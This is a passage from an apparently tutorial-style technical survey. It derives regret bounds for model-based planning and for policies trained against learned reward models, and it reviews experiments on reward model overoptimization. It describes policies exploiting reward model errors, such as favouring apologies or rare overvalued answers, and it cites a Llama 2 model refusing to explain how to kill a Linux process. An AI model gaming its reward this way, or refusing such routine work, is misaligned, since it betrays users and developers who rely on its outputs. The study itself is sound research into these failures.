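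Their guarantee doesn't require the model class to contain the true dynamics. If the planner works well and the exploration data cover a good policy, then after enough rounds either the algorithm has found a good policy or no model in the class fits the combined data well. In the second case, the developer can see the high training error and try a richer class. With Batch, the developer gets no such warning, because the model can fit its training data well and still produce a bad plan.

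The developer can't compute ε from samples, because each sample shows one next state but not its probability. Log loss is a usable substitute, but the regret bound is then proportional to the square root of the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true dynamics. Making the bound ten times smaller therefore requires a divergence a hundred times smaller.

### The helicopter experiments

Ross and Bagnell tested both methods on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. It had to hover in one task and perform a "nose-in funnel" in the other, circling a vertical axis four times with its nose pointing inward. Random forces disturbed it throughout. They used only linear models and repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds.

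The exploration data came from one of three sources: points near the desired flight path with a little noise added, an expert controller, or the same expert with noise in its controls. In the hovering task, every method collected 100 state transitions per round, for 50 rounds without a control delay and 100 rounds with a one-step delay. The delay made the next state depend on information missing from the current one, so no model in the class could be exact. For the funnel, the methods collected 500 transitions in each of 100 rounds and fitted a separate linear model for each time step.

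The iterative method beat Batch in both tasks with all three sources of exploration data, and it eventually flew well with each of them. In each version of the hovering task, Batch did well with only one of the three. The iterative method also eventually outperformed the expert at hovering. The expert's controller came from a linear approximation around the hover point, but the disturbances pushed the helicopter far from that point. The iterative method fitted its model to the states the helicopter actually reached.

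Abbeel and Ng's loop improved on its first controller but then stopped improving. It differed from the balanced method mainly in collecting no expert data after the first round, so this result supports splitting data collection evenly between the expert and the learned controller.

### How far and how hard to plan

Collecting new data is one way to limit the damage from model errors. Another is to limit how far the planner can move from the policy that produced the data. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound from earlier work by Xu and colleagues that separates the two. If rewards are at most 1 in size, ε_m is the model's average divergence from the true dynamics on the logged policy's states, and ε_π is the new policy's largest divergence from the logged policy in any state, then

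|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ √2 × T² × (√ε_m + 2√ε_π)

A perfect fit to the logged policy's states removes only the first term. The second depends on how far the planner moves from the logged policy, and in the ledge example it is infinite. The bound is also very loose. With T = 100, a policy divergence of just 0.0001 allows an error of 283, almost three times the maximum return. Wei and colleagues also point out that keeping ε_π small can defeat the purpose of planning, which is usually to improve quickly on the logged policy.

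Planning less thoroughly can help too. In *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023) reran the helicopter task with an algorithm called LAMPS. Ross and Bagnell's method planned in each new model until the plan stopped improving, while LAMPS made a single planning pass along the desired flight path. With the same amount of real data, LAMPS learned a better controller and used far less computation. In a maze task, LAMPS also outperformed a method that updated its policy in the states the policy itself visited. Vemula and colleagues attribute this to LAMPS improving its policy only in states from the exploration data, so it didn't exploit model errors elsewhere. But LAMPS depends more heavily on good exploration data.

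The type of planner also matters. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compares two planners on the same neural network model. One samples many action sequences and keeps refining the best ones. The other follows the model's gradient to adjust a single sequence. In a maze, the gradient planner's results kept improving in the model but not in the simulator, while the sampling planner showed almost no gap between the two.

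They then tried to fix the gradient planner with a DAgger-style loop, running its plans in the simulator and training the model on what happened. As an alternative, they trained the model on small changes to the states and actions chosen to make its predictions as wrong as possible. The success rates were:

| Planner and model | PushT (pushing a block) | Wall (navigation) | PointMaze (navigation) |
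|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient planner, original model | 76% | 80% | 68% |
| Gradient planner, model retrained on its plans | 76% | 80% | 88% |
| Gradient planner, model trained on worst-case changes | 92% | 96% | 98% |
| Sampling planner, original model | 92% | 82% | 92% |

Retraining on the plans helped in only one of the three tasks, and even there the gap between model and simulator didn't shrink. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data may not be the main cause. The worst-case training made the predicted outcome change more smoothly with the actions, so the gradient planner had fewer bad plans to get stuck on. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee assumes good planning in every round and low online regret. A neural network trained and searched by gradient descent may not meet either condition, so these results don't contradict the guarantee. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*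 (2026), by contrast, says that mixing a planner's real failures into the training data can fix much of the problem.

### Better prediction, worse control

A model can also mislead a planner because it is trained for the wrong kind of accuracy. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem "objective mismatch". Developers train the model to predict the next state but use it to earn a high return, and better predictions need not raise the return. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a small model that predicts images. It may use its limited capacity on the background, which fills most of the picture, and fail to capture a small moving object that matters for control.

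Vemula and colleagues describe a task in which only one decision matters. They compare a model that is accurate only for that decision with one that is accurate everywhere except there. The second has the lower prediction error but produces the worse policy. In an experiment on a similar task, standard fitting selected the second model. When the researchers instead compared the predicted and actual next states by the return that would follow from each, the fit favored the first.

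Lambert and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,000 models of a pole-balancing task and 2,400 models of a running robot. On expert data, models with better predictions tended to earn more reward. On data spanning the whole range of states and actions, there was no clear relationship. They also searched for changes to the last layer of one pole-balancing model that would lower the reward without making its predictions worse. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's likelihood score on its validation data rose slightly. Ordinary training doesn't involve searching for such a model, but the result shows that a model can have a good validation score and still earn low reward.

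A partial remedy is to give more weight to training examples near the best trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing that trajectory in advance. Models trained only on points very close to it did worse, because they predicted poorly when the controller strayed from it. A policy trained to imitate a driver who never leaves the middle of the lane has the same problem.

Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, suspects that objective mismatch explains much of what people blame on compounding error. If the maximum total reward is fixed, the error in a model's predicted return grows only in proportion to the horizon, which is as good as most other methods can achieve. This result assumes that error is measured by the probabilities of next states, but developers often minimize the average distance between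 predicted and actual images. A model with a small average distance can still predict images that could never occur, and its later predictions then start from an impossible state. Distance is a suitable measure when similar states lead to similar returns, as in many simple control problems.

Training a model to predict only rewards can fail too. Suppose a coin toss decides whether left or right earns a reward of 1, and the policy sees the coin before choosing. The recorded choices were random. A correct model simulates its own coin toss, so its predicted reward differs from the recorded one half the time, and its average squared error is 1/2. A model that always predicts a reward of 1/2 has an error of only 1/4. Minimizing this error therefore selects the wrong model, in which the best policy's return is 1/2 instead of its true value of 1. Jiang uses a construction like this to show that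 even unlimited data won't correct the mistake.

### From dynamics models to human feedback

Lambert and Calandra, who had both worked on the 2020 paper, extended objective mismatch to reinforcement learning from human feedback in *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023). In their comparison, the reward model plays the role of the dynamics model. Developers assume that a higher reward-model score means a better language model, much as they assume that better dynamics predictions mean better control.

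They add a third part, the tests that developers use to judge the finished model. A mismatch can then arise between any two of the reward model, the policy, and the tests. Overoptimization is one mismatch between the reward model and the policy. As a sign of mismatch between the reward model and the tests, they note that reward models typically agree with only 60–75% of held-out human comparisons, and that nobody knows how much of the remaining disagreement is avoidable. One of their examples of the resulting behavior is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program.

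Lambert and Calandra also note that a robot's environment supplies a true reward, so researchers can check whether a better dynamics model leads to better control. Human feedback supplies no such reward, so they argue that many remedies from model-based reinforcement learning won't transfer directly. They recommend testing reward models more thoroughly, combining several of them, and studying systems in which developers retrain the reward model on data from users of the deployed policy. This retraining resembles Ross and Bagnell's loop, but Lambert and Calandra don't use its guarantee or its rule for balancing the data. Their position paper has no experiments of its own and no bound on regret, and its comparison is based on the mismatch between training goals.

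## From a reward model's error to the regret of the policy trained on it

A reward model's mistakes can cause a policy to choose bad answers, much as the false shortcut caused the planner to go over the ledge. The policy's regret bound is easier to derive than the planner's because a whole answer counts as one action, so no mistake can affect a later action. The derivation takes two steps to get from the reward model's error on its training data to the regret of the policy trained with that model.

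J(π) is the average true reward of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) is its average learned reward. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1. π* is the policy with the highest J, and π̂ is the policy trained on the learned reward.

### Two steps from error to regret

As with the planner, we can split the regret into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

If training works well, π̂ has at least as high a learned reward as π*, so the middle bracket is at most zero. The regret is then at most the amount by which the reward model undervalues the best policy plus the amount by which it overvalues the trained one.

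With a KL penalty, training maximizes the learned reward minus a multiple of the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. The middle bracket still can't be positive if π* is defined as the best policy among those whose KL divergence from the reference policy is no larger than that of π̂.

The second step relates these two errors, which are averages over answers that π* or π̂ would write, to the error on answers from the reference policy, π_ref. Let e(y) = r̂(y) − r(y) be the reward model's error on answer y. Weighting each error by its probability ratio, as before, gives

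average error under π = sum over y of π_ref(y) × [π(y)/π_ref(y)] × e(y)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is never more than the product of the two root-mean-squares. So

|average error under π| ≤ √C(π) × ε

where ε is the root-mean-square error on the training distribution, and the *coverage coefficient* C(π) is the average of [π(y)/π_ref(y)]² over that distribution. Tang and colleagues, whose own coefficient is √C, prove this inequality for learned rewards. Applying it to both policies gives

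J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (√C(π*) + √C(π̂)) × ε

The reference policy has C = 1. If a policy keeps only the best 1% of the reference policy's answers and gives them in the same proportions, each of those answers becomes 100 times as likely and C = 100. The average error can then be up to ten times ε.

Tang and colleagues show that if the prompts in use also differ from those in the comparison data, the two shifts multiply. For example, with a factor of 3 from the prompts and a factor of 10 from the policy, √C can reach 30.

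Developers can't calculate ε directly because it depends on the true reward. Scoring the policy's answers on more prompts gives a more precise estimate of Ĵ(π̂), but it doesn't change the difference between Ĵ(π̂) and J(π̂).

### Rewards are known only up to a constant per prompt

The reward model predicts choices from differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes none of its predictions. Comparisons therefore can't determine the level of the scores for a prompt, and ε as defined so far could be huge even for a reward model that ranks every answer correctly.

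A constant like this doesn't affect regret, because regret compares two policies on the same prompts and the constant cancels. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removes it by *centering*, which means subtracting the average score of the reference policy's answers to a prompt from every score for that prompt. The paper centers the true rewards in the same way, then measures the error between the centered scores and the centered rewards.

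The centered error averages zero under the reference policy. We can therefore subtract 1 from the probability ratio in the sum above without changing the result, and the bound becomes

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (√(C(π*) − 1) + √(C(π̂) − 1)) × γ

where γ is the root-mean-square of the centered error. For the reference policy, C − 1 = 0, so the bound charges a policy only for moving away from it.

The constant can also affect how well a reward model learns. Developers who have numerical scores for individual answers can fit either the scores or the differences between answers to the same prompt. Lee and colleagues tested both on 1,000 prompts with 1,000 language model answers each, using scores from three existing reward models as the truth. With 512 scored answers per training prompt, fitting differences lowered regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% for the three models. But fitting scores worked better in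 a simulated task that had no prompt-only term and whose data rarely compared answers of different quality.

### The policy that a KL penalty produces

How large C(π̂) becomes depends on how far training moves the policy. With a KL penalty, training maximizes

Ĵ(π) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

As Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, set out, the best policy for this objective has a simple form:

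π̂(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can check the formula by substituting it into the objective, which then equals β log Z − β × KL(π, π̂). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π = π̂ gives the maximum. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies Z and every numerator by the same factor, so the policy doesn't change.

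Training multiplies the reference policy's odds of giving one answer rather than another by exp(lead/β), where the lead is the first answer's score minus the second's. Halving β therefore squares this factor. For a lead of 0.5, the factor is about 1.6 at β = 1, 148 at β = 0.1 and 22,000 at β = 0.05.

Huang and colleagues note that if rewards lie between 0 and R, the penalty keeps every probability ratio π̂(y)/π_ref(y) below exp(R/β). That makes C(π̂) finite, but with R = 1 and β = 0.05, exp(R/β) is about 485 million.

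They also prove that if a policy comes close enough to the best value of the penalized objective, it must cover the best policy, meaning that it gives a reasonable probability to the answers the best policy favors. Without a penalty, this can fail. If two answers have almost the same reward, a policy that always gives the first is almost as good as one that always gives the second, but neither covers the other. The constant in Huang and colleagues' result grows like exp(2R/β), so the guarantee is weak when β is small.

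### One bad answer in a thousand

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain bad answer to a prompt one time in 1,000. The true reward of this answer is 0, but the reward model gives it 1. Every other answer has a true reward of 0.5, and the reward model scores them all correctly.

On the reference policy's answers, the mean absolute error is 0.001 and the root-mean-square error ε is √0.001, or about 0.032. If people compared fresh pairs of answers from the reference policy, only about one pair in 500 would include the bad answer, so the mistake would barely affect the results of an ordinary test.

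The KL-penalized formula gives the trained policy exactly. The best policy never gives the bad answer and earns 0.5. The regret below compares only true rewards, without the penalty.

| Policy | Probability of the bad answer | Average learned reward | Average true reward | Regret | C(π̂) | √C(π̂) × ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.001 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.032 |
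| β = 1 | 0.002 | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.0008 | 1.0004 | 0.032 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.565 | 0.435 | 0.065 | 17.5 | 0.132 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.978 | 0.022 | 0.48 | 915 | 0.957 |

Every row uses the same reward model, so the error on the training distribution is constant. The regret still rises by a factor of nearly 600 as β falls from 1 to 0.05.

As β falls, the probability of the bad answer rises quite suddenly. It exceeds that of all the other answers combined when exp(0.5/β) passes 999, at β = 0.072. Making the answer rarer delays this only a little. If the reference policy gave it once in a million times, the threshold would be β = 0.036, half as large.

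The example also shows that the second step of the bound can be tight. Only the bad answer has an error, and that error is 1, so a policy's average error equals its probability of giving the bad answer. At β = 0.05, the average error and the bound, √C × ε, are both 0.957. At β = 0.1, the average error is 0.129 and the bound is 0.132.

At β = 1, the bound is about 19 times too large, but centering the error removes this slack. The trained policy's average error exceeds the reference policy's by exactly √(C − 1) × γ at every β. This is because there are only two kinds of answer, and the ratio minus 1 and the centered error both average zero over them. The two quantities must therefore be proportional, which makes Cauchy–Schwarz an equality. So no factor smaller than √(C − 1) would work in general.

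The first step of the bound is looser here, since the regret is half the error. According to the reward model, switching to the bad answer gains 0.5, but it actually loses 0.5, and the bound counts the whole difference of 1 as regret. If the bad answer's learned score were only just above 0.5 and β were small enough, the policy would still give the bad answer, but the error would be only about 0.5, so the first step would be nearly tight too.

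### Greedy and pessimistic policies

The bound contains two coverage coefficients. Developers can do little about C(π*), because any method will have trouble recognizing good answers if they are rare in the comparison data. Developers have more control over C(π̂), since they decide how to use the reward model.

A *greedy* policy always gives the answer with the highest learned reward. That answer isn't known in advance, so a guarantee has to cover every answer that some reward model in the class might rank first. For each prompt, Lee and colleagues take the rarest such answer, y, and compute 1/π_ref(y). The average over prompts is an all-policy coverage coefficient, C_all, and they prove that the greedy policy's regret is at most 2√(C_all − 1) × γ. In the example, C_all is 1,000 and the bound is about 2, which guarantees nothing when rewards can't exceed 1.

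A *pessimistic* policy subtracts the largest error the reward model could be making. It maximizes

Ĵ(π) − γ × √(C(π) − 1)

with Ĵ computed from centered scores. This quantity is never more than the policy's true centered reward. The pessimistic policy π̂ therefore satisfies

J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − γ√(C(π̂) − 1) ≥ Ĵ(π*) − γ√(C(π*) − 1) ≥ J(π*) − 2γ√(C(π*) − 1)

The first and last inequalities follow from the error bound, and the middle one holds because π̂ maximizes the pessimistic score. The regret is at most 2√(C(π*) − 1) × γ. This bound does not depend on the coverage of π̂.

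In the example, we can treat the ordinary answers as one kind of answer, which the reference policy gives 99.9% of the time. On the original scale, the pessimistic score of the bad answer is 1 − 0.999 = 0.001, while that of an ordinary answer is 0.5 − 0.001 = 0.499. The pessimistic policy so gives ordinary answers, and its regret bound is 0.002.

A pessimistic policy with the same γ would reject the rare answer even if it deserved a reward of 1, and would then lose 0.5. Lee and colleagues also point out that the method requires the reference policy's probabilities and a useful upper limit on γ, which developers may not have. The guarantee fails if the limit is too low, and a limit that is too high keeps the policy very close to the reference.

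A KL penalty is a rough form of pessimism, but it subtracts a different amount. A policy that always gives the bad answer incurs a KL penalty of β × log 1,000, or about 0.35 at β = 0.05. That is less than the answer's lead of 0.5, so the KL penalty doesn't stop the bad answer from taking over, whereas the pessimistic penalty of 0.999 does. The pessimistic penalty is also proportional to γ, so it falls automatically as the reward model improves. Developers choose β, and nothing in the KL penalty itself ties that choice to the reward model's error.

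### Best-of-N sampling

*Best-of-N* sampling uses a reward model without retraining the policy. It draws N answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward. It can return an answer y only if it draws y at least once, which happens with probability at most N × π_ref(y) by the union bound. No answer can therefore become more than N times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so C(π̂) is at most N.

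In the example, best-of-N returns the bad answer whenever it appears among the N samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N. This probability is about 1% for N = 10, 10% for N = 100 and 63% for N = 1,000, and the corresponding regrets are 0.005, 0.048 and 0.32. N therefore limits the regret, but a large N allows nearly as much regret as a small β.

A small N can also add regret, because the sample may contain no really good answers. Best-of-N doesn't maximize the learned reward over all policies, so the middle bracket in the first step can be positive. The regret bound in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) includes a term for this, which shrinks as N grows. The rest of the bound is the worst error on any answer, multiplied by the sum of two square-root coverage terms, one for the answers that the learned reward ranks highest and one for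 those that the true reward ranks highest. Because it uses the worst error instead of the average, the bound is above 1 in the example and gives no information.

Aminian and colleagues mainly study *soft* best-of-N, which picks one of the N samples with probability proportional to exp(r̂(y)/β). As N grows, it approaches the KL-penalized policy with the same β. With β = 1 and a very large N, soft best-of-N would give the bad answer about 0.2% of the time, while ordinary best-of-N would give it almost every time.

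They tested soft best-of-N with a small language model, Olmo-2 1B, and used a larger language model's judgements as the true reward. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N got worse at large N, and soft best-of-N declined less. Their theory predicts that ordinary best-of-N is better when the learned reward is perfect, since randomness in the choice can then only lead to worse answers.

### Measuring the rise and fall

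In this example, the true reward only falls, because all the ordinary answers are equally good and the policy gains nothing by learning to prefer one over another. A real reward model correctly identifies many differences in quality, so the true reward usually rises before it falls.

Gao and colleagues measured both parts of this curve in 2022, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the learned reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and they set aside 10% of these comparisons for testing. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against each learned model, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

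They described the results in terms of d, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. With fitted constants a and b, which differ between methods and reward models, the gold score's gain was

best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

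Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it predicted new results well up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not change the gold score, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

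In these experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, because the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, whether or not training used a penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach a similar gold score, so the same KL divergence can correspond to very different amounts of optimization. This is also a reason to distinguish KL divergence from coverage. In the example, β = 0.1 produces a KL divergence of only about 0.5, but C is 17.5, because squaring the ratio gives more weight to an answer whose probability has risen 129-fold.

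Normally distributed noise in the scores can't by itself explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the learned reward is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, the true reward then rises half as much as the learned reward, so it keeps rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall requires a different kind of error, or noise with a different distribution. Errors that are largest among the highest-scoring answers, as in the example, would produce the fall.

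### Later tests of the curve

Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods. The study used GPT-4's judgements of which answer was better in place of a gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for a bias toward long answers didn't prevent the decline. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes overoptimization as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

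Aouad and colleagues revised the picture in 2026 by asking how the height of the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons. Their theory treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m such draws is typically about σ√(2 log m) above the average. A policy with a KL budget of K can do about as well as choosing the best of e^K answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about the rest. If a share p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt, then

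gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first term in the minimum applies even to a perfect reward model, so staying close to the reference policy limits the benefit as well as the risk. The second term limits what anyone can gain from a given set of comparisons, no matter how they fit the reward model.

To test how the peak gold score depends on M, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and learned models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. M ranged from 600 to 300,000. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and measured the highest gold score that best-of-N reached at any N up to 8,192. For the smallest learned model, a linear fit in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The results were similar when they reweighted the answers according to the KL-penalized formula instead of using best-of-N.

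A line in log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the preferences were noisy. For the smallest model, the experiment therefore can't distinguish √log M from log M, though with noiseless preferences the square root fitted the larger models better. The gain grows slowly in either case. If it were exactly proportional to √log M, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by about 40%.

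The theory explains the height of the peak in true reward but not the fall after it. In its main construction, the learned reward is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, so optimizing it never lowers the expected true reward. A neural network fitted to comparisons has no such guarantee.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) challenges ordinary accuracy tests more directly. Its reward models are language models that read two stories and choose the better one. One kind is trained on examples of correct verdicts and answers immediately, while the other is trained by reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts and reasons before answering. The gold judge, which has 32 billion parameters, was trained on pairs of Reddit stories in which one had more votes, and then labeled the training data for the smaller judges.

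The judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often than those that answered immediately, at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train policies through *online DPO*, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and learns from the judge's choices. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately produced the better policy according to the gold judge.

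One run trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with a reasoning judge of the same size. The policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge had a rating of 542, although a comparable off-the-shelf judge agreed with the gold judge only 60.0% of the time, against 83.2% after training. Partly trained reasoning judges could also produce better policies than more accurate, fully trained ones.

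These results fit the two-step bound, since accuracy on a fixed set of stories measures something like ε but not C. Raychev and colleagues similarly argue that it matters where a judge disagrees with the gold judge, as well as how often. But they did not measure the judges' agreement on the policies' own stories during training, so the cause remains uncertain. The two kinds of judge also differ in how they were trained, so the results don't show that reasoning itself makes a judge worse to train against.

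The gold judge may have the same weakness as the judges it evaluates. It agreed with 79% of the Reddit preferences on held-out pairs, but people wrote those stories, and the trained policies may write quite different ones. A smaller follow-up with a different learned judge was inconclusive.

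## Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

The table compares the derivation for a cloned policy with the one for a policy trained on a learned reward. π* is the expert in the imitation column and the policy with the highest true reward in the reward column, where an answer's reward lies between 0 and 1.

| | Cloning an expert | Training on a learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| What training fits | A policy π̂ that copies the expert's actions | A reward model r̂, and then a policy π̂ that scores highly on it |
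| Where developers measure the error ε | States the expert visits | Answers from the reference policy π_ref |
| Where performance counts | States the learner visits | Answers from the trained policy π̂ |
| What links the two | The learner's own mistakes, which take it off the expert's path with probability at most Tε | The probability ratio π̂/π_ref, summarized by the coverage coefficient C |
| What caps the loss | T²ε, and never more than T | (√C(π*) + √C(π̂)) × ε, and never more than 1 |

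### What the two have in common

Held-out accuracy on the reference data is the wrong test for both imitation learning and reward modeling. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, calls the reward model's problem "the alignment analogue of covariate shift". Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, conclude that accuracy on held-out comparisons can't guarantee a good policy, because the reward model must also be reliable on the answers that optimization will favor. *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)* (2026) describes the same problem in behavior cloning, where an error that barely changes the training loss can do a lot of harm once the policy acts.

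More of the same data may not help either. The kart still left the track when it was trained on more laps from the human driver. Similarly, more comparisons can't correct a reward model that is too simple to match human preferences everywhere. Ackermann and colleagues point out that, even with unlimited comparisons, the reward model that best fits the reference policy's answers is guaranteed to be best for the current policy only at the first update.

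If the model class contains the truth and the reference data include every kind of input, enough data will eventually fix both problems, but collecting it could take a very long time. To get 100 examples of an answer that the reference policy gives once in a million times, people would have to look at about 100 million answers.

A cleverer algorithm can't remove the problem entirely. For imitation, there are tasks in which no learner can avoid quadratic growth from a fixed set of demonstrations. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a counterpart for learned rewards. Take any method that chooses answers using a reward model with root-mean-square error ε, and any achievable coverage level C of at least 16. There is then a problem in which some policy with coverage of at most C beats the method by at least

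¼ × √C × ε

With C = 100 and ε = 0.02, the method loses at least 0.05. The pessimistic policy described earlier loses at most about 0.4 at the same coverage and error. The second bound is about eight times the first, but both grow with C and ε in almost the same way.

### Where the shift comes from

A cloned policy leaves the expert's path only by making a mistake, so the distribution of states it visits differs from the expert's by at most Tε in total variation distance. This bound shrinks in proportion to the error and is zero when the learner makes no mistakes.

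We can derive a similar limit for a KL penalty. The reference policy pays no penalty, and the trained policy does at least as well on the penalized objective. So β times the KL divergence is at most the gain in learned reward. If learned rewards lie between 0 and 1, that gain is at most D, the total variation distance between the two policies' answers. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that the KL divergence is at least 2D². Therefore β × 2D² ≤ D, and

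D ≤ 1/(2β)

The limit for cloning contains ε, but this one contains only β. A perfect reward model would move the policy too.

Without a limit on coverage, any positive root-mean-square error ε in the reward model allows a loss of almost the full reward range. Suppose the reference policy gives one answer with probability ε². The reward model scores this answer 1, but its true reward is 0. All other answers have a true reward of 0.99, and the model scores them correctly. The root-mean-square error is then √(ε²) = ε, but a policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer loses 0.99, however small ε is. For a cloned policy with a fixed horizon, the loss would go to zero along with ε.

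A KL penalty protects against this only weakly. If the bad answer's learned reward exceeds the others' by L, the answer takes over once β falls below about L/(2 log(1/ε)). In the earlier example, where a bad answer appeared once in 1,000 times, L was 0.5 and ε was 0.032, so the threshold was 0.072. To halve that threshold, the developer would have to reduce ε to its square, 0.001.

The analogy holds better under a strong KL penalty, which makes the optimizer resemble an imitator, but such a penalty also removes most of the reason for training the policy. With β = 10, D is at most 0.05, the same limit as for a cloned policy with Tε = 0.05, so errors in the reward model do little harm. Because true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy's true reward also can't rise or fall by more than 0.05.

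Another reply is to choose a better penalty and tie it to the error. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm. This lowers the limit on the ratio from exp(R/β), where R is the reward range, to about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit falls from about 485 million to 21. In the one-in-1,000 example, a policy that always gave the bad answer would incur a χ² penalty of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, far more than the answer's lead of 0.5, whereas the KL penalty at the same β was only 0.35.

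Huang, Block and colleagues show that if β is set close to ε/√C(π*), the regret under a χ² penalty is at most a constant times √C(π*) × ε. The loss then goes to zero with the error, as it does automatically in cloning. However, a developer usually knows neither ε nor C(π*). Tuning an ordinary KL penalty instead does not always work. Huang, Zhan and colleagues give an example for direct preference optimization in which every β either allows overoptimization or keeps the policy too close to the reference.

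### Stumbling into errors and selecting them

The analogy breaks because training on a learned reward favors answers that the reward model overestimates, which are more likely to get high scores. A driving policy trained by imitation reaches the edge of the road by accident, and its training doesn't favor places where it steers badly.

Suppose a prompt has 100 possible answers. Ninety are ordinary, with a true reward of 0.6, and the reward model scores them exactly. The other ten are unusual, with a true reward of 0.4. The model's error on each unusual answer is +0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability, independently of the others, so it scores each one 0.7 or 0.1. The highest score is 0.7 unless the model underestimates all ten unusual answers, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

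| How the policy picks an answer | Average learned reward | Average true reward | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 100 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| At random from the ten unusual answers | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Highest learned reward | 0.70 | 0.40 | +0.30 |

When a policy reaches the unusual answers by accident, their scores are too low as often as they are too high. Picking the answer with the highest score turns an error that averages zero into an overestimate of 0.3 and gives a lower true reward than choosing at random. Liu, Shi and Sun compare this *selection effect* to selective inference, the statistical problem of drawing conclusions about things chosen because the data made them look good. They argue that the relevant quantity is the loss at the answer optimization selects, not the average error.

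*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a language model case in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and overoptimization followed. A policy cloned from the training answers would apologize about as often as those answers do, but a policy trained on this reward model is rewarded for apologizing more.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models such mistakes by splitting the learned reward into two parts:

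r̂ = α × q + (1 − α) × s

Here q is the probability that an answer is acceptable, and s is a spurious feature such as an apology. Suppose α = 0.8. A plain answer with q = 0.6 and s = 0 scores 0.48, while an apologetic answer with q = 0.4 and s = 1 scores 0.52. With a KL penalty of β = 0.01, training multiplies the odds of the apologetic answer over the plain one by exp(0.04/0.01), or about 55. The paper gives its own two-answer example, in which optimization lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward seemed to predict acceptance well in training.

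Best-of-N sampling makes the selection effect stronger as N grows. Huang, Block and colleagues bound its regret by two terms, leaving out constants and logarithms:

C(π*)/N + √N × ε

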